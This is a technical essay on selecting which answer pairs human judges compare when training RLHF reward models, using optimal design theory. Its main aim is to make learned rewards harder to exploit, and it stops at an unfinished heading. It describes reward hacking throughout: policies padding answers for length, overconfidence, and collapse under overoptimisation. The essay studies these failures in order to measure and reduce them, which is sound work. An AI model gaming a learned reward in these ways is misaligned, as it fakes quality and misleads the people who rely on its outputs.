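# Choosing which pairs to compare so that a learned reward is hard to exploit

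## Paired comparisons, learned rewards and how rewards are exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements instead of a hand-written objective. Judges pick the better of two answers to the same request. A statistical model turns many such picks into a score for any answer, called a reward, and further training makes the system produce answers that score highly. The same method works for robots, where judges compare two stretches of behaviour.

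Each comparison is a judgement of which of two answers is better, and these judgements cost money. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one, with the data arriving in weekly batches over about six weeks. A team can therefore pay for only a fixed number of comparisons, far fewer than the pairs available. A thousand prompts with eight answers each give 28,000 pairs. If the budget covers 2,000, the team has to choose which 2,000 the judges see.

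By default, the team would pick pairs at random. Statistical design theory, an older field that studies how to get the most precise estimate for a given cost, offers an alternative. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, says this could cut labelling costs by 80%. But the team is about to train a system against the estimated reward, so it also needs that reward to stay accurate as the system optimises for it.

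### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward learning rests on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score $r$ and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored item a chance of $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 1/1.368$, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the judges' actual picks most probable.

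There are too many possible answers to estimate a separate score for each, so a reward model computes the score from features of the answer. In the simplest version $r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\phi$ a list of numbers describing the two, and $w$ a list of weights to estimate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that fitting $w$ is then an ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences between answers $A$ and $B$, $\phi(x,A) - \phi(x,B)$. For large language models the features usually come from the network's last layer (4,096 numbers in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model), and engineers train the whole network along with the weights $w$.

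The formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a given prompt leaves each predicted preference unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal the shift. The training objective below shows why this is harmless.

The choice of pairs determines which of the reward's weights can be learned from the comparisons. If the two answers in every pair have the same length, the comparisons carry no information about the weight on length. If the longer answer is always more accurate, in proportion to its extra length, the data determine only a combination of the two weights, and a reward based only on length fits as well as one based only on accuracy. Adding a few pairs that compare a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one would distinguish the two rewards.

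### From candidate answers to a trained policy

The full procedure runs as follows.

1. A starting model, usually one that engineers have already fine-tuned on good demonstrations, generates several answers to each prompt. These answers make up the candidate pool.
2. The team chooses pairs from the pool. The rule it uses is the design; random sampling, which gives every pair the same chance, is the baseline.
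3. Judges compare the two answers in each chosen pair. Lambert stresses that the winner need not be a good answer, only better than the one beside it.
4. The team fits the reward model to the comparisons.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy (the system in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability) so that it earns more of the learned reward.

Weekly delivery limits the second step. A team can revise its choice of pairs a handful of times as results come in, but not after every judgement.

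The last step includes a restraint. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

averaged over prompts. Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy, normally the model as it stood before this step. The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference: it is zero when the two give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. According to the chapter on regularisation in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty. The chapter also lists what comes out when optimisation runs off the rails: repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of special characters.

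The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Adding ten points to the reward for every answer to a prompt multiplies all the right-hand sides by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized, so the undetermined shift doesn't change the policy. However, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can still produce different policies. Dividing by a small $\beta$ in the exponent also magnifies small reward errors. At $\beta = 0.02$, a value from one of their experiments, scoring an answer 0.1 too high multiplies its odds against any correctly scored answer by $e^5$, or about 150.

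Two shortcuts are common. Best-of-n leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers from it and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution to express the reward as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The difference goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the policy can be fitted directly to the comparisons. DPO still learns an implicit reward, and the choice of pairs matters to it for the same reasons.

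### How training exploits a learned reward

Exploitation, or reward hacking, happens when training raises the learned reward while the true reward (what the judges or designers want) stalls or falls.

A reward model need not be bad to be exploited. If a hundred answers are equally good and the reward model's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-100 returns an answer whose learned reward is, on average, 2.5 points above the mean, and the entire gain is error. Liu and colleagues make the general point that, because optimisation selects for error, what matters is the error at the outputs it selects, not average accuracy over the comparisons.

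Length is the best-documented case. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on rewards learned from three data sets. One of them, WebGPT, holds about 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to open questions. Judges preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of pairs, barely more than chance. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the learned reward had an average correlation of 0.72 with length. After training, the average answer had grown from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. When the researchers sorted answers into narrow length bands, they found that the reward had risen by only 0.02 points within bands, out of a total rise of 0.82, so about 98% of the apparent improvement was due to length.

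The true reward probably did not fall in this case. Simulated judges, built from commercial language models, preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's 58% of the time. But a policy trained on a reward that measured only closeness to a target length won 56% of the time, and the simulated judges may themselves favor longer answers. The safer reading is that the learned reward rose a lot while quality changed little.

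Singhal and colleagues also tried something close to a change of design. They discarded comparisons until length no longer predicted the winner, then fitted the reward again. On a set of technical questions, answers then averaged 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated judges preferred them to the standard model's answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT the correlation with length vanished, but accuracy on held-out pairs dropped to 52.6%, close to guessing. On a third set, of synthetic dialogue preferences, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The method worked well on just one of the three sets, and discarding comparisons already paid for is a poor substitute for choosing them well. Still, the experiment shows that the choice of pairs used to fit the reward can change what the policy does.

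Length bias has since reversed in several reward models rather than disappeared. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on correct answers to school mathematics problems, each in a short version (about 170 words) and a padded one (about 480). All five showed a bias. The oldest model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to remove that preference, penalised padding so heavily that they ranked concise wrong answers above long correct ones.

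Correcting one error in a reward by hand can lead the policy to exploit another error in the same reward. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from the reward during training, answers became shorter as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty.

### Three sources of error

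The errors that training exploits come from different places, and choosing better pairs does not help equally with all of them.

One source of error in a learned reward is having too few comparisons in some direction. A direction is a combination of features, such as "longer but no more accurate". If few pairs differ along it, its estimated weight is mostly noise, and when the true weight is zero, the estimate will be positive about half the time. Training then pushes the policy along that direction even though this doesn't improve the true reward. Collecting four times as many comparisons of the same kind roughly halves the error. Classical experimental design aims to reduce this error, using an information matrix to track how precisely the comparisons determine the weight in each direction.

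Errors also arise when the reward model cannot express the true reward, which statisticians call misspecification. Suppose judges prefer answers of medium length. A reward that is linear in length can only keep rising or keep falling as answers get longer, so it pushes the policy towards very long or very short answers. More comparisons would make the estimate of the line more precise but would not correct this error.

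A learned reward can also be exploited through outputs unlike any that judges compared. Suppose the candidate pool held answers of 50 to 300 words, and longer answers in that range really were better. The fitted reward may be perfect there and worthless at 1,000 words, and training on it pushes answers towards that length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a high learned reward usually goes with real quality early in training, but that strong optimisation later pushes the policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered. This is one reason Lambert wants the compared answers to come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Poor coverage also limits what testing can reveal. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed evaluation set can distinguish a correction that removed a bias from one that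 moved it elsewhere or overshot, even if the evaluators know the true reward.

These sources overlap. Unfamiliar outputs cause harm when their distance from the training data magnifies a small error in a weight, or when the policy leaves the range in which the reward model's form was good enough. A model with the right form and precise weights stays accurate on them. Better-chosen pairs from the existing pool can help reduce errors in the weights, but fixing an inadequate form requires new candidates or a different model.

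Design theory would be an easy remedy for reward exploitation if most of it came from a shortage of comparisons in the directions that matter. Experiments with ensembles, which average the scores of several reward models, give a first indication of how much does. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that training a policy on one reward model could fail to improve the policy's score under another model fitted to the same comparisons, so the comparisons had evidently left a good deal undetermined. Averaging reduced exploitation, especially when the models differed from pretraining onwards, but did not end it, because all the models made some of the same mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports this finding with a proof that a growing ensemble leads to the policy that suits the average reward, including any bias the models share.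 *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement between the models does not reveal an error common to all of them.

The error that averaging removes is an unreliable measure of how much is due to scarce data rather than misspecification. Models fitted to the same comparisons share the same gaps, so averaging can leave errors that better pairs would have fixed. For example, if no pair sets a short accurate answer against a long inaccurate one, every model may end up rewarding length. Averaging also smooths out some disagreement about outputs far from the whole pool, which no choice among the existing pairs would reach.

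A cleaner test would use the same pool, reward model and number of comparisons in two arms, choosing the pairs by design in one and at random in the other. It would then train a policy on each learned reward and measure the true reward of both policies. If scarce data are the main problem, the policy trained with designed pairs should achieve a higher true reward, most clearly when there are few comparisons. If the main problem is misspecification or unfamiliar outputs, design will give a more precise estimate of a reward that is still wrong, and training may exploit it just as easily.

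## Measuring whether a reward is harder to exploit

A team needs a measure of exploitation to test whether designed pairs yield a reward that is harder to exploit than one learned from random pairs. The easiest candidate to compute is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons set aside before fitting in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Most reward-model benchmarks report it, but it only loosely predicts the results of training.

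### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Suppose a reward model ranks all answers correctly except for one kind, which makes up 1% of the answers to each prompt. These answers are worthless, but the reward model scores them above all others. About 2% of random pairs contain one, so accuracy on random pairs is still at least 98%. But best-of-500 sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of 500 answers to a prompt, returns one of these worthless answers more than 99% of the time.

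In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the quality of the policy it produces. They made ten versions of a data set, each with a different share of labels flipped, and fitted a reward model to each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward for the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the true gain from best-of-n and 0.61 with the true gain from PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm). Reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Random label flips are a fairly benign source of error. Changing which pairs are compared alters which features the reward model gets wrong, and accuracy may predict policy quality even less well in that case.

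Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce. Different policies are likely to produce different answers, so a reward model that works well for one may work badly for another.

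A reward model trained on designed pairs and one trained on random pairs need to be tested on the same pairs. If each arm of the study instead sets aside a tenth of its own comparisons for testing, the first model is tested on designed pairs and the second on random pairs. A design that favours close contests will then look worse because close contests are harder to predict. Even with shared test pairs, high accuracy doesn't show what will happen when the reward is used for training.

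### The gold-reward experiment

Measuring the true reward directly would mean paying people to judge outputs from every stage of every training run. Researchers usually simulate the judges instead.

1. They pick a known reward, the gold reward, to stand in for the judges. It is usually a large reward model.
2. The gold reward labels the chosen pairs.
3. The researchers fit a reward model to those labels alone, without the gold scores.
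4. They optimise a policy against the learned reward and keep copies from several stages.
5. They score each copy's outputs with both rewards and plot the two averages against the distance from the reference policy.

The learned reward normally keeps climbing. Exploitation shows up as a gold curve that flattens or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this set-up in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a 6-billion-parameter model as the gold reward and, in each of 100,000 pairs, labelled the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing, fitted reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to the rest, and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, and its peak was higher with larger reward models.

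More comparisons also gave higher gold scores and less exploitation, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons was no better than training for one, but training on 8,000 distinct comparisons was much better. A study that fits a whole network to 500 comparisons per arm could therefore find no difference between designs only because neither reward model learned anything. The threshold may be lower for today's pretrained models, so a team should check that the reward model trained on randomly chosen pairs beats chance before comparing designs.

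The choice of gold reward largely determines what the experiment can show. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers generally make the gold model much larger than the learned one to mimic human preferences, which are too complex for a reward model to reproduce. This builds misspecification into the test. If the gold reward is instead a weighted sum of the same features that the learned reward uses, the learned reward can be wrong only in its weights, which is the most favourable case for a good design. Running both versions would show how much of a design's advantage remains under misspecification.

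### Distance and the shape of the curve

The distance on the horizontal axis is the KL divergence or, more often, its square root, $d$. For best-of-n there is an exact formula, with natural logarithms:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive the formula, let $u$ be the probability that a draw from the reference policy scores below the returned answer on the learned reward. For a single draw, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, its density is $n u^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, $\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$, which equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$ because $\mathbb{E}[\log u] = -1/n$. This gives 0.64 for $n = 4$ and 5.22 for $n = 500$. The formula does not depend on the reward model, so two designs tested at the same $n$ have the same KL divergence from the reference policy, unless many answers tie, which makes the real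 divergence smaller.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward under best-of-n follows

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $R$ is the gain over the reference policy, $a$ is the initial slope and $b$ sets how quickly exploitation eats into the gain. They chose the form from results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it successfully up to $n = 60{,}000$. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$.

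In an invented example, random pairs give $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, so the gain peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$. A design that halves $b$ without changing $a$ moves the peak to $d = 5$ and doubles the peak gain to 2.5.

| $n$ | KL | $d$ | True gain, $b = 0.2$ | True gain, $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 5.22 | 2.28 | 1.24 | 1.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
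| about 200 billion | 25 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

At $n = 4$ the two rewards are nearly indistinguishable. Researchers have tested D-optimal selection, which chooses pairs to minimise the joint uncertainty about all the reward's weights, at $n = 500$. There the better reward is clearly ahead, but neither has reached its peak, so in this example a best-of-500 test would miss the collapse. Best-of-$n$ sampling can't reach the second peak at any feasible $n$, so reaching it takes reinforcement learning.

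Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients differently. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true reward would rise by a fixed fraction of any increase in the learned reward. That fraction would be one half if the noise and the true reward had the same variance. Gao and colleagues attribute the true reward's eventual fall, and hence $b$, mainly to outputs outside the reward model's training data.

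A simple case suggests that better pairs should help from the start of training. In this case, the true reward is linear in the features, the learned reward has the right form but imprecise weights, and the features follow a normal distribution under the reference policy. Training with a KL penalty then gives a true gain of exactly $\sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma d$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward across reference answers and $\rho$ is its correlation with the learned reward. Imprecise weights lower the slope of this line but don't make it curve. A design that raised $\rho$ from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the gain by 29% at every distance. If there were so few comparisons that $\rho$ came out negative, the true reward would fall from the first step. Real features are not normal and real rewards are not linear, so better weights may also affect $b$, but a team should still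 look for a benefit in the early slope and not only at the peak.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning followed a different curve, $R(d) = d(a - b\log d)$, and used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and related methods, using a commercial language model's preferences in place of a gold reward. A quadratic in $d$ fitted those results about as well. The fitted curves are useful summaries, but they do not support conclusions about distances beyond those tested.

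### Scoring reward models by overoptimisation

Since 2025 researchers have turned these curves into a way of grading reward models. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, define the degree of overoptimisation as the area between the gold and learned curves, divided by the area under the gold curve:

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^{k} |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^{k} f(x)\,dx}$$

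Here $f$ is the gold curve, $g$ the learned one and $k$ the largest distance tested. A value of zero means the two curves coincide. In the invented example, if the learned reward rises as $d$ in both arms, $\gamma$ up to $d = 2.5$ is 0.5 for the random pairs and 0.2 for the designed ones. Because $\gamma$ depends on $k$ and on the scale of the two rewards, both arms need the same $k$ and the same normalisation.

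Kim and colleagues computed $\gamma$ for 14 public reward models on 500 mathematics problems, drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem and using correctness as the true reward. The resulting $\gamma$ accounted for more than 70% of the variation in the accuracy of policies trained with PPO. This supports testing reward models with best-of-n before running reinforcement learning, which takes more compute, although testing one reward model still required over 500,000 generated answers.

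Kim and colleagues also looked for substitutes for $\gamma$ that take less computation. They measured accuracy on pairs built like those of an existing benchmark, which match a human-written correct solution with a language model's wrong one. This accuracy accounted for at most about 3% of the variation in $\gamma$. The human solutions were much shorter than machine-written ones, so length alone could separate many pairs. In a stricter test, they drew three correct and three wrong answers from assorted models and counted a success only when every correct answer outscored every wrong one. Results on this test accounted for 94% of the variation with one policy and 84% with another. Held-out comparisons can therefore be informative if the test pairs are hard and varied. But the tests that tracked $\gamma$ most closely were not the best predictors of PPO results, and Kim and colleagues advise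 against making $\gamma$ itself the target.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) reran the gold-reward experiment at a larger scale to measure how much additional comparisons help. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs. They fitted reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and tested each on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gold reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99% of the variation, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57%. A plain logarithm did almost as well as the square-root curve. The pattern held when the simulated judges made Bradley-Terry errors, which reversed about a third of the labels.

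Because growth is this slow, a study comparing designs should be large enough to detect a small effect. If a good design helped as much as doubling the labels from 2,000 to 4,000, the fitted curve implies that it would raise the peak by about an eighth as much as the whole 500-fold increase did. A fivefold gain in efficiency, equivalent to the 80% saving mentioned in Stanford's course slides, would raise it by about a quarter as much. These estimates are rough, because the experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs for each, and a design might supply information that extra random pairs lack. Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain, but their proof assumes that pairs are chosen without using information about the rewards, so it does not cover active selection.

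### A fair comparison of two designs

Each arm of the study should have the same number of labels and the same candidate pool. If the arm testing a pair-selection method also receives newer or more varied answers, we cannot separate the effect of selecting pairs from that of having better candidates. The labels an active method uses to train its first rough model count towards its total.

The random and designed arms should draw from the same pool, with duplicates and unusable answers already removed. The team should tune the reward model's learning rate, regularisation and stopping point as thoroughly for the random arm as for the designed one. Running random sampling at two and four times the budget as well lets the team estimate how many random comparisons one designed comparison replaces.

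Each seed should cover the entire procedure: the draw of pairs, the judges' noise, the fitting of the reward model and the training of the policy. Testing one pair of policies on thousands of prompts compares those two policies precisely but provides little evidence about the designs that produced them. Suppose that peak true reward varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the design raises its mean by 0.2. With five runs per arm, the standard error of the difference is 0.19, almost as large as the effect. Detecting the effect with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level requires about 35 runs per arm, or fewer if the arms share pools and starting weights so that the team can compare them run by run.

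Full training at that scale is often impractical. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call it the gold-standard test of a reward model but prohibitively expensive, and they predict its outcome from cheaper tasks. A reasonable compromise is to run best-of-n for every seed and reinforcement learning for a subset of seeds chosen in advance. Best-of-n needs only one large set of answers per prompt. If the $N$ answers are ranked by learned reward from lowest to highest, the answer at rank $i$ is the best of a random subset of $n$ with probability $\binom{i-1}{n-1}/\binom{N}{n}$. Averaging the gold scores with these weights for each $n$ gives the whole curve without sampling more answers.

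Equal optimisation pressure is harder to apply in reinforcement learning, because the effect of the penalty $\beta$ depends on the scale of the learned reward. A reward whose values vary little may seem hard to exploit only because the policy has barely moved from the reference policy. The team should put both rewards on the same scale using answers from the reference policy, train at several penalties or for several durations, and compare the arms across the whole range of distances from the reference policy.

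Comparing rewards at equal KL divergence works within one training method but not between methods, and a small KL divergence does not rule out exploitation. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training while its proxy reward rose. The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007, compared with 0.19 for best-of-2 sampling.

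Every policy should start from the same reference policy, because one that has already trained on another reward would carry that reward's errors into the new test. The reward should also stay frozen during training. If the team collects new comparisons along the way, it is testing the effect of updating the reward as well as the design. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated rounds of fitting the reward reduce exploitation, with most of the improvement in the first three, and that restarting from the base policy each time was the most robust option.

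The final judge should have had no part in training. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) gathers evidence that language models acting as judges favour their own outputs and favour models trained on data from related models. Safer judges include people who did not label the training pairs, an answer key, or a model from another family. In a gold-reward experiment, the gold model both supplies the labels and defines the true reward. This is legitimate, but a second judge can show whether people would recognise a gain in gold reward as an improvement.

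### Which outcomes to report

The peak true reward is the most a policy can gain from a learned reward if training stops at the right moment. Outside a simulation, nobody can see how the true reward changes during training, so the team should also report the true reward at a stopping point fixed in advance. Taking the highest point of a noisy reward curve also exaggerates the peak. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and scoring it on another avoids this.

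It helps to compare the peak with what was achievable. Wen and colleagues train a second policy directly on the gold reward with identical settings, then divide the true gain of the policy trained on the learned reward by that of the second policy. If training on the learned reward gains 1.2 points and training on the gold reward gains 2, the ratio is 0.6.

Two rewards with equal peaks can differ greatly in how far performance then falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports the peak, the result at $n = 512$ and the drop between them, with correct answers as the true reward. On school mathematics problems, selection by an ordinary reward model peaked at 79.3% accuracy and ended at 71.5%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, where the reward model was of little use to begin with, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Averaging the two drops would hide this difference. The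 drop also grows with the range of $n$ tested, so both arms of a comparison must be tested up to the same $n$. If an arm is still rising at the largest $n$, its peak is unknown.

The rate of collapse is the share of seeds in which the policy ends up worse than the reference policy by the true reward. An average can hide these collapses. If one design gains 1 point in every run, and another gains 2 points in eight runs out of ten but loses 3 in the other two, their averages are equal, yet most teams would prefer the first. The team should set the threshold for a collapse before looking at the results. Detecting rare collapses also takes many seeds, because a design that collapses in 10% of runs has a 59% chance of showing no collapse in five runs.

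An increase in true reward can hide a specific failure. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies whose task success rose during training while one kind of error became more common. The team should therefore score known weaknesses, such as padding or unwarranted confidence, separately. It should also add a general capability test, because training against a weak judge can make a policy lose abilities that the judge doesn't evaluate.

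## Computing a D-optimal set of comparisons

A team running the designed arm of such a study needs a rule for how many labels to give each candidate pair. Statisticians developed such rules for ordinary regression around 1960. The rules carry over to comparisons, but the best design then depends on the scores that the comparisons are meant to reveal. It is easiest to start by assuming that the team has a rough guess at those scores.

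### The information in one comparison

For the linear reward $r = w^\top \phi$, write $x = \phi(A) - \phi(B)$, so that a judge prefers A with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w^\top x})$. The label adds $\log p$ to the log-likelihood of $w$ if A wins and $\log(1-p)$ if B wins. Differentiating twice with respect to $w$ gives the same result in both cases, $-p(1-p)\,xx^\top$. With the sign reversed, this is the Fisher information of the comparison:

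$$I = p(1-p)\, x x^\top$$

The outer product $xx^\top$ is a $k \times k$ table of the products of every two entries of $x$, where $k$ is the number of reward weights. The information measures how sharply the likelihood falls as $w$ moves away from its best value, and therefore how tightly the label constrains $w$.

Information from independent labels adds up. If pair $i$ receives a share $\xi_i$ of $N$ labels, the total is $N M(\xi)$, where

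$$M(\xi) = \sum_i \xi_i\, p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i x_i^\top$$

is the information matrix per label. For large $N$ the estimated weights have a covariance matrix of about $M^{-1}/N$, and the estimated reward gap between two answers with feature difference $x$ has a variance of about $x^\top M^{-1} x / N$.

The factor $p(1-p)$ gives more weight to pairs with close scores. It is 0.25 when the scores are equal, 0.197 when they differ by 1, 0.105 when they differ by 2 and 0.018 when they differ by 4, so a label on that last pair carries about a fourteenth of the information of a label on an equally scored pair with the same features. A useful pair also has to differ in a direction that the other comparisons cover badly. Two copies of the same answer have equal scores, but comparing them gives no information because $x$ is zero.

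### Criteria for a good design

One design may give a more precise estimate of the weight on length and another of the weight on accuracy, so to rank designs we have to reduce each one's matrix to a single number. Four criteria for doing this matter here.

| Criterion | What it minimises | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | $\det M^{-1}$ | The volume of the joint confidence region for all the weights |
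| A-optimality | $\mathrm{tr}\, M^{-1}$ | The average variance of the weights |
| G-optimality | $\max_i x_i^\top M^{-1} x_i$ | The variance of the worst-predicted candidate pair |
| c-optimality | $c^\top M^{-1} c$ | The variance of one chosen combination of weights, $c^\top w$ |

Minimising $\det M^{-1}$ is the same as maximising $\det M$. D-optimality has become the default partly because it doesn't depend on units. If a team measures length in characters instead of words, every design's determinant changes by the same factor, so the ranking of designs doesn't change, whereas the A-optimal design would. But D-optimality treats all directions as equally worth knowing, including those in which training will never push the policy. A team that knows which direction matters can use c-optimality, or weight the criterion by the policy it will train.

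To compare a design $\xi$ with the D-optimal design $\xi^*$, statisticians use the D-efficiency

$$\left( \frac{\det M(\xi)}{\det M(\xi^*)} \right)^{1/k}.$$

Multiplying $N$ by a factor $c$ multiplies the determinant of the total information by $c^k$, so taking the $k$th root puts the ratio on the scale of label counts. A design with 50% efficiency needs twice as many labels as the optimum to reach the same determinant.

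### The equivalence theorem

A pool of 28,000 pairs allows an enormous number of designs, and no team can check them all. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, made the check unnecessary. Their theorem concerns regression with constant noise, but it covers comparisons once each $x_i$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, with the probabilities held at their assumed values. Define the scaled prediction variance of a pair as

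$$v_i(\xi) = p_i(1-p_i)\, x_i^\top M(\xi)^{-1} x_i.$$

Then three statements about a design are equivalent: it maximises $\det M$; it minimises the largest $v_i$ over all candidate pairs; and its largest $v_i$ equals $k$, the number of weights.

Most of the proof is short. The average of $v_i$, weighted by the shares, is $\mathrm{tr}(M^{-1}M) = k$ for every design, so the largest $v_i$ cannot be below $k$. Moving a small share of the labels to pair $i$, taken proportionally from all the pairs, changes $\log \det M$ at the rate $v_i - k$. If no $v_i$ exceeds $k$, no such move increases $\log \det M$. Because $\log \det M$ is a concave function of the shares, a design that no small move can improve is the best one overall.

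The theorem therefore lets us check whether a design is optimal, regardless of how it was found. We compute $v_i$ for every candidate pair, including those the design leaves out, and the design is optimal if the maximum is $k$. If the maximum is larger, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means implies that the design's efficiency is at least $k / \max_i v_i$. For example, a design with a maximum of $1.01k$ is at least 99% efficient.

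The variance in the theorem includes the factor $p(1-p)$, unlike the variance in the usual definition of G-optimality. The two criteria give the same design when $p = 1/2$ for every pair, but they can give very different designs when $p$ is far from $1/2$ for some pairs.

### A simple algorithm

The certificate also supplies a search method.

1. Compute the feature difference $x_i$ of every candidate pair, and use the assumed scores to get $p_i$.
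2. Give every pair the same share.
3. Compute $M$ and then $v_i$ for every pair.
4. Stop if the largest $v_i$ is below $1.01k$.
5. Otherwise shrink all shares by a factor $1 - \alpha$, add $\alpha$ to the share of the pair with the largest $v_i$, and return to step 3. The step that raises the determinant most is $\alpha = (v_i - k)/\big(k(v_i - 1)\big)$.
6. Multiply the final shares by the number of labels and round to whole numbers.

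If $M$ has no inverse in step 3, some combination of features has the same value for both members of every pair. The team then has to drop a feature, find new candidates or add a prior, as described below.

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) recommend the Frank-Wolfe algorithm for large pools, which also moves weight step by step towards the best single candidate. In their experiments, they used a general-purpose convex solver and found that computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of candidates.

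*Optimal designs for third-order interactions in paired comparison experiments* (Nyarko, 2019) uses the standard terms, calling a set of shares an approximate design and a list of whole-number label counts an exact one. Kiefer and Wolfowitz point out that the best exact designs are hard to find and change with $N$, while rounding a good approximate design loses only a factor of about $1 + O(1/N)$. This loss is small when labels far outnumber the pairs in use. Mukherjee and colleagues show that some optimal design always uses at most $k(k+1)/2$ candidates, so rounding every share up adds at most that many labels. On a budget of 2,000 labels, that is at most 55 extra with 10 features, but it could be 5,050 with 100 features, which makes the guarantee useless.

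In that case the team can build the exact design directly, one label at a time. Let $\Sigma$ be the inverse of the information collected so far. As Stanford's slides show, a label on a pair with feature difference $x$ raises the log-determinant by

$$\log\left(1 + p(1-p)\, x^\top \Sigma\, x\right).$$

The team picks the pair with the largest gain, updates $\Sigma$ and repeats. The update depends only on the feature difference and the assumed $p$, not the judge's answer, so the team can fill a weekly batch before any label comes back. Skipping the updates would fill the batch with near-copies of the same comparison.

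A design can also give several labels to one pair. The formula counts each label as new information, which is reasonable if the labels come from different judges, but one judge asked about the same pair five times will mostly repeat the first answer.

### Three answers worked by hand

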